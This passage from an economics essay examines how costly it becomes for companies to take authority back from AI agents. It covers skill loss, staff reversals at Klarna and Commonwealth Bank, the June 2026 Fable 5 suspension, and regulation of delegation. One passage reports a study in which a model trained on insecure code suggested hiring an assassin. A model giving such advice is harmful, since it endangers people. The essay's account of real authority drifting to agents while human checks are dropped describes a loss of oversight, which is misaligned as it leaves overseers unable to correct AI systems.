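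The cost of taking authority back has at least five parts. The table gives invented figures for a company that hands all its purchasing to an AI agent. The company had 20 buyers before the handover. Each year a quarter of those who remain leave, and the company does not replace them.

| Part of the cost | What the company has to do | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Retrain the buyers who are still there | $75,000 | $120,000 |
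| Missing staff | Hire and train replacements | $200,000 | $480,000 |
| Systems built around the AI | Restore records and procedures that people can use | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Contracts | Pay the vendor to end the agreement early | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Rivals who keep their agents | Bear higher costs than they do until purchasing recovers | $75,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |

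Suppose the managers discover a fault in the agent that will cost the company $1 million if they leave it in charge. If they discover it after one year, taking the decisions back costs less than that. After three years it costs more, so they put up with the fault. They still have the formal authority to dismiss the agent, but much of the real authority has moved to it without anyone changing its mandate.

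### Lost skill

The most direct evidence that professionals lose skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors began using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. If AI caused the whole fall, doctors working without it would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before.

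But AI may not have caused it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence on whether clinicians do worse without AI after getting used to it.

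*The enrichment paradox* (2026) collects figures from other fields. In one study, 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after long use of autopilot. In another, students who had practised with unrestricted GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions scored 17% lower in exams without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the drop, so how people use AI seems to matter as well as how much.

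*The enrichment paradox* also estimates how fast skills fade, and its fastest rate is about 25 times its slowest. But it fits each rate to a decline that had already happened, so the close fit does not test its predictions. The student result may also reflect a failure to learn, whereas an experienced buyer would have to forget what she already knew. None of these figures measures the skills of buyers or loan officers.

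People may not notice that they are losing a skill. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), professionals who used an AI planning system called RadPlan described getting worse at planning by hand and at checking quality. They recalled near misses they had not previously connected with lost skill. One physicist sometimes doubted their own judgement even when they disagreed with the AI. These personal accounts are not measurements, but they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on its staff to report when they can no longer take over from the AI.

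Competition discourages people from preserving a skill. In the same discussions, one participant replied to the concerns with "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." A firm that slows down to keep its staff in practice is at a disadvantage now, while rivals that let their skills lapse may not need them for years.

### Companies that brought people back

Some companies have already restored human staff. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and that Klarna was recruiting people again. It kept the assistant and added staff for customers who wanted to speak to a person.

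Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision faster. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The finance workers' union challenged the cuts, saying that calls were increasing and managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs.

Both reversals were fairly easy, but we can learn little from them about the later years in the table. The Australian bank acted within weeks, before it had lost most of the people concerned. Klarna was recruiting for work that many people can learn quickly. A company would find it much harder to replace a purchasing manager who had known its suppliers for 15 years.

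Both companies could also recruit from a large pool of experienced workers. If most firms hand the same work to AI, fewer people will learn it, and a firm that wants to turn back may find nobody to hire. How hard it is for a firm to turn back therefore depends partly on what other firms do, as with the wider loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

The best-documented case of an AI system suddenly becoming unavailable began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that an order received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a more restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign nationals from its other customers, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its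 other models kept working. The government let some approved partners use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. The developers proposed changes to software projects and recorded which Claude model had helped.

| | Fable 5 available, 9–12 June | Suspended | After its return, 2–15 July |
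|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Claude-assisted changes that named Fable 5 | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |

The developers stopped using Fable 5 within a day, and most moved to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Counting all their work, they each submitted 5.0 changes a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out. The share of changes accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, but this difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Hua suspects that the older model could already do most of the tasks that developers hand to AI.

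That is good news for anyone who needs a fallback for routine work, but developers accepted their own changes in 95% of the cases that Hua sampled, so a similar acceptance rate doesn't show that the code was equally good. The study also covers developers who work in public, so it provides little evidence about a company that had built its operations around the model.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that some workflows stopped mid-task. Companies that reached the models through large cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. Customers usually had no contractual remedy. Their continuity plans covered a supplier that failed, but not one legally barred from delivering.

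The suspension was an easy test of reversibility. Nobody had used Fable 5 for more than three days, and *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) cites the research firm Forrester's view that companies had not yet integrated it deeply. The same supplier also offered a close substitute. Most importantly, the developers whom Hua followed switched to another AI model, so they didn't have to remember how to work without AI. The episode is therefore evidence of how hard it is to change models, but it reveals almost nothing about lost skill or missing staff. It also didn't test what happens when one company turns back alone, because every customer lost Fable 5 at once.

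The model returned under different conditions. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) reports that a stricter filter sent more ordinary coding requests to Opus 4.8, and that many customers soon had to buy extra credits to use Fable 5. These changes may explain part of the drop from 82% to 27% in Hua's figures. Another likely reason is that people try a new model heavily in its first few days.

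Some customers may have left altogether. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% two weeks later. The Chinese GLM models rose from almost nothing to 6.7%. *Quantitative Analysis* attributes much of this to the suspension. But a new GLM model came out on 16 June at a tenth of Fable 5's price and would probably have won users anyway. Anthropic's share had also been only 19.1% in the week before the release.

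### Testing reversibility before it is needed

A second supplier is the protection with the best evidence, because the June suspension tested the ability to switch models. The second supplier has to be independent of the first. Buying Fable 5 through a different cloud platform would not have helped, nor would switching to Opus 4.8 if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models. McCann quotes a company founder's advice to write a second model into contracts. A company can also send 5% of its purchases through that model all year to check that it works.

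Woodward and Rogoyski suggest open-weight models as one hedge, since a company can run them on its own computers, where nobody can switch them off remotely. They compare dependence on American AI with dependence on GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The possibility that the United States could deny access in a crisis was enough for its European allies to pay for their own system, Galileo. However, a second AI model does not protect against a weakness that both models share. If forged invoices fool both, for example, people have to take over.

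Scheduled periods of human operation would show whether staff can still take decisions back from an AI system. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and since 2013 their regulator has encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand when conditions allow. Some pilots have failed tests of situational awareness, which suggests that practice needs to cover judgement as well as handling the controls. In a purchasing department, buyers could spend one day a month choosing suppliers without seeing the agent's proposals, and the company could compare their prices and mistakes with the agent's. There appear to be no published results from a test like this with an AI agent that makes economic decisions.

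Dixon's rule for shifting authority back to a reference process has no term for how much that process declines when nobody has used it for a year. If the process depends on people, the company has to add the cost of keeping them ready.

The minimum trained staff can be much smaller than the old department. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 bills that the company treasury pays each month are urgent, such as taxes and payments to suppliers who would otherwise stop delivering. If one person can handle 200 bills a month, two people can keep the company running and a third can cover illness. Paying every bill on time would take ten people. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats the skills of such a reserve as an investment, complicated by AI that keeps improving and workers who can leave. Both give a company reasons to invest too little, because better AI makes the reserve look unnecessary and a rival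 may hire the people the company has trained.

The reserve and the practice days are a form of insurance. Suppose they cost the purchasing company in the table $60,000 a year and reduce its reversal cost after three years from $1.5 million to $600,000. The company pays $180,000 over the three years to save $900,000 if it has to reverse, so the insurance is worthwhile if the chance of reversal is above 20%. It can be worthwhile at a lower chance too, because managers who can take decisions back for $600,000 no longer have to tolerate a fault that costs $1 million.

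The company should also record how long work takes to return to normal in each practice takeover. Since January 2025, European Union law has required financial firms to test their plans for leaving suppliers of critical computer services. A firm can carry out such a plan by switching to another supplier, so a successful test doesn't necessarily show that people could make the decisions themselves.

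The recorded time is most useful when the company compares it with how long it can operate without the agent. Suppose a factory keeps three days' worth of parts. If its buyers need two days to take over, the company can withdraw the agent's authority without stopping production. If a year later the buyers need five days, it can't, even if its contract lets it dismiss the agent at any time. It should then narrow the agent's mandate or train more buyers until a takeover again takes less than three days.

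## Where does the comparison with post-communist reform fail?

A company can practise taking decisions back from an AI agent, one department at a time, whereas a finance minister in 1990 could not restore central planning for a week to test whether the ministries could still run it. A company can also give half its orders to an agent, leave the rest with its buyers and compare the results, which a country with only one economy could not do. These differences make AI delegation easier to study than reform was, but in most other respects it is harder to predict or control.

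### Nothing to copy

Reformers in Warsaw and Moscow could visit West Germany to see a market economy at work. But Roland recalls that economists had no theory of how to get from a planned economy to a market one. They didn't know what would happen when a government freed prices in a country without markets, or how to make firms cover their own losses after the state had rescued them for decades. Organised crime often grew where reformers had expected markets, and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia broke up.

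Post-communist reformers could study existing market economies, but there is no economy run largely by AI to study. In Dewatripont and Roland's terms, that means more aggregate uncertainty, which makes a cautious first step more valuable as long as the step reveals something. A firm can find out fairly easily whether an agent buys printer paper well. It can't find out what happens when agents do most of an economy's buying, selling and lending, because nobody can test that on a small scale. The lack of a model is therefore a weak reason to delay giving an agent a single task, but a strong reason to limit the total authority that AI systems hold.

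No finished AI economy exists, so no country can copy one the way Russia copied Western company laws that its courts couldn't enforce. A single organization could still make a similar mistake, for example if a town council copied Anthropic's use of AI without the means to make it work.

### Interests and learned goals

Economists understood that a factory manager freed from central planning wanted to earn money and keep his job, and sometimes to steal. Competition and the threat of bankruptcy could make him careful with costs, and where courts worked, they could deal with theft.

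An AI agent pursues whatever goals its training produced. Hadfield and Koh compare designing an agent to writing a contract, because no designer can specify what the agent should do in every case, and it fills the gaps in ways its owner may not expect. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model then suggested that a user who had trouble with a spouse hire an assassin, which it had not done before this training.

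Bankruptcy threatens an AI agent's owner, not the agent itself. Mandates and checks therefore have to provide some of the discipline that self-interest provided in market reforms, which is a reason to hand over decisions more slowly.

Shared errors also matter more than individual ones. Suppose 1,000 households each want one bag of coffee a week and have AI agents buy it. If some agents buy slightly too much and others slightly too little, the errors cancel out and sellers still see demand for about 1,000 bags. If all the agents run on a model that overestimates by 10%, sellers see demand for 1,100 and the price rises, although nobody wants more coffee. Hadfield and Koh warn that prices could then stop reflecting what people want. Agents' mistakes don't always hurt shoppers, though. Hadfield and Koh also cite work by Dai and Koh in which the mistakes push prices down far enough to leave consumers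 better off overall.

Developers may eventually turn this difference into an advantage because they can, at least in principle, choose an agent's motives, whereas a government could not choose a factory manager's. Reliable control over agents' goals would make faster delegation safer. It would also create a new bargaining problem. Each owner benefits from an agent that is hard to satisfy, but if two agents each hold out for 70% of the gain, they will never reach a deal.

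### Agents that change during the handover

Polish managers in 1995 were much the same kind of people as in 1990, so a government could learn about them over several years. AI developers replace their models far more often, and Hadfield and Koh caution that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

The company treasury described earlier pays 2,000 bills a month and needed 15 months of correct payments before it could raise the agent's limit from $5,000 to $50,000. If the vendor replaces the model every four months and the company restarts its count each time, it never sees more than 8,000 payments by the same model. That is enough to show an error rate below about one in 2,700. If the company will accept a loss of at most $10,000 a month, it can never raise the limit above about $13,000.

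The company could keep an old model for longer, if the vendor allows it, or count some of the evidence from the previous version. It could also share results with other companies. Ten companies of the same size testing the same model would reach 30,000 payments in six weeks, though this helps only if their payments and fraudsters are similar. Without such sharing, the company could have reason to give a rapidly improving agent a smaller mandate than one that stayed the same.

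### A change that nobody has to approve

Governments usually chose post-communist reform. *How Reform Happens* (Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer, 2026) shows that this is also true of ordinary economic reform, using data on 3,590 attempts to change regulations in 189 countries between 2005 and 2022. An official body had to propose each reform, and others could then veto it. In rich countries, 80% of the reforms that required new laws succeeded. The success rate was 95% for "technological" reforms, such as online tax returns, which typically need neither a new law nor a minister's decision.

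A public body that hands decisions to AI under existing law is probably closest to this last group, so it may meet little resistance. Australia started Robodebt without asking parliament to change the law. A debate over a new law might have revealed that the existing one did not allow the scheme.

A firm may delegate decisions to AI without anyone formally proposing it. A purchasing manager starts to accept an agent's suggestions, then stops reading them, and no official learns of the change. Competition can spread the practice. Suppose two courier firms each earn 10 a year while people check their agents' prices and routes. If one drops the checks, it can cut its prices and earn 13, while the other falls to 4. If both drop them, each earns 7, because they pass the savings on to customers through lower prices and have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

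Each firm does better by dropping the checks whatever the other does, but if both drop them, both end up worse off than when they started. A common rule requiring the checks could keep them at 10. Whether a government should impose one also depends on the effects on customers, who gain from the lower prices, and on other people, whom the mistakes may harm.

Competition can also slow delegation when a firm's errors harm the firm itself. Klarna began hiring people again after it found that quality had fallen. The pressure to delegate too fast is greatest when the errors harm someone else, such as a borrower who never learns why a bank refused her a loan. A government could correct this with taxes or temporary bans, but only if it knew about the delegation.

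Decentralised adoption has an important advantage over reform by decree. When a government frees every price on the same day, any mistake affects the whole country. Thousands of firms adopting AI separately can try different agents, set different limits on them, and learn from one another's failures. They lose much of this protection if they all rent the same few models.

In late 2026 no single body has as much control over what firms let AI decide as governments had over reform. Their control was incomplete. Some Chinese villages divided up communal land before Beijing approved, and Soviet refineries diverted oil without permission. But a government that wanted to change the pace of reform still controlled the main laws and prices.

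### Who can slow delegation in late 2026

A government can tighten the rules on what organisations may let AI decide without changing the rules on how companies build or release AI models, and vice versa. Public debate often treats both as rules about the pace of AI.

| Rule or proposal | What it limits | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to a human decision under EU data protection law | Fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person | In force |
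| EU duties for high-risk AI | How companies build and use AI for hiring, personal credit, public benefits and similar purposes | Postponed |
| Early US government access to top models | Release of new models | In operation; voluntary on paper |
| Anthropic's delay and waiting period | Training of new models, and their use in AI research | Voluntary |
| Three bills in the US Congress | Development and release of advanced models | Not law |

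The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when a contract requires such a decision or the person explicitly agrees to it, but that person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Only individuals have this right, so a company that loses an order because of a customer's AI agent can't use it.

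The word "solely" seems to let firms avoid the rule by having a person sign off on each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even if a person signs the refusal. Britain has moved towards faster delegation with a 2025 law that allows most fully automated decisions, provided people can contest them and ask for human intervention.

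The EU's AI Act comes closest to an official sequence for delegation, because it singles out uses where mistakes can seriously harm people. Organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assign trained people with enough authority to oversee those systems. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for many uses, including hiring and personal credit. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had delayed the starting dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Choosing suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses, so a company can let an agent do it without meeting these duties.

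The postponement gives companies and standards bodies time to prepare, but AI systems can spread in the meantime. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so sellers have some reason to release their products before then. A gradualist would normally want supervision in place before AI systems are given more decisions to make.

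China's May 2026 policy on agents, which reserves some decisions for users, is another attempt to govern delegation directly. Elsewhere, private companies hold much of the control. Banks that stop outside agents from moving customers' money slow that kind of delegation more than any of the American measures in the table do.

### Rules on building AI

The US government can hold back a new model. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it said that no license would be required. Within weeks, however, officials had cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models through an export order, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing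 System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that the result was a licensing system in practice.

None of this determines which decisions a firm may give to a model once it is on sale. The same is mostly true of the three bills described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further and let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. It could affect delegation indirectly by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

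In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

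Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has also acted alone, postponing the training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

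These proposals cover the development of AI, so a hospital or bank could still hand over all its purchasing during those six weeks using models already on sale. Rules on developing AI and rules on delegating economic decisions overlap inside AI companies, where a model that leads research also holds some economic authority. The 14-day wait limits that delegation directly.

Slower development could even help firms delegate more, because they would have longer to observe each model, though the models would be less capable. If the treasury's vendor replaced its model once a year instead of every four months, the company would see the same model make 24,000 payments and could raise the limit to about $40,000.

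Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made the September proposal. Karpf's concern is a good reason to prefer a law to a company's promise, and Amodei is asking for a law. But the concern also applies to the law's details, since a leading company may favour a speed limit that keeps it ahead.

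Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that American states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees for advanced models but sees room for national rules to override state ones on more ordinary questions, such as content labelling. Rules about who may let an agent approve a loan could easily be treated as ordinary questions, in which case states might lose some of their power over everyday delegation while keeping it over the most advanced models.

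### Whether organisations will set the pace anyway

All these efforts to slow AI development may matter less than their supporters and opponents think. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They point out that AI may discover drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of them, argued that in some fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons.

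Evidence from finance supports them. Banks have had capable models for several years, yet the British survey found hardly any firms whose agents act largely by themselves. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading agents. Many business decisions, such as whether to take out a long-term loan, are also open-ended.

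AI research itself provides the strongest evidence against them. Anthropic is unusually well prepared, but the rapid growth it reports in Claude's share of its research suggests that an organisation can change very quickly when its staff trust the system and can test its work. The developers in Hua's study took up Fable 5 within days of its release. They already had the tools and habits they needed, so adopting a stronger model required almost no organisational change.

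The need for organisational change probably slows the first handover of a decision more than later ones. A bank may spend two years deciding whether to connect an agent to its lending system. After that, each new model can arrive as a software update, and staff may check its proposals less as it improves. Staff would keep formal authority, but real authority would shift to the agent at close to the speed of AI development. The British survey would miss much of that shift, so its low figures support Kapoor and colleagues' argument mainly as it applies to formal authority.

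Slow organisations also don't necessarily delegate decisions in a sensible order. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Meanwhile, software already manages ride-hailing drivers. People tend to resist handing over decisions when they can see a threat to their jobs and habits, whether or not those decisions would be the hardest to take back.

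Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake. They would ask whether each obstacle does anything useful. If a bank makes a manager sign every loan an AI system proposes but allows no time to read the file, the customer waits longer and gains little protection. Replacing the signature with a quick, effective appeals process could make lending faster and safer.
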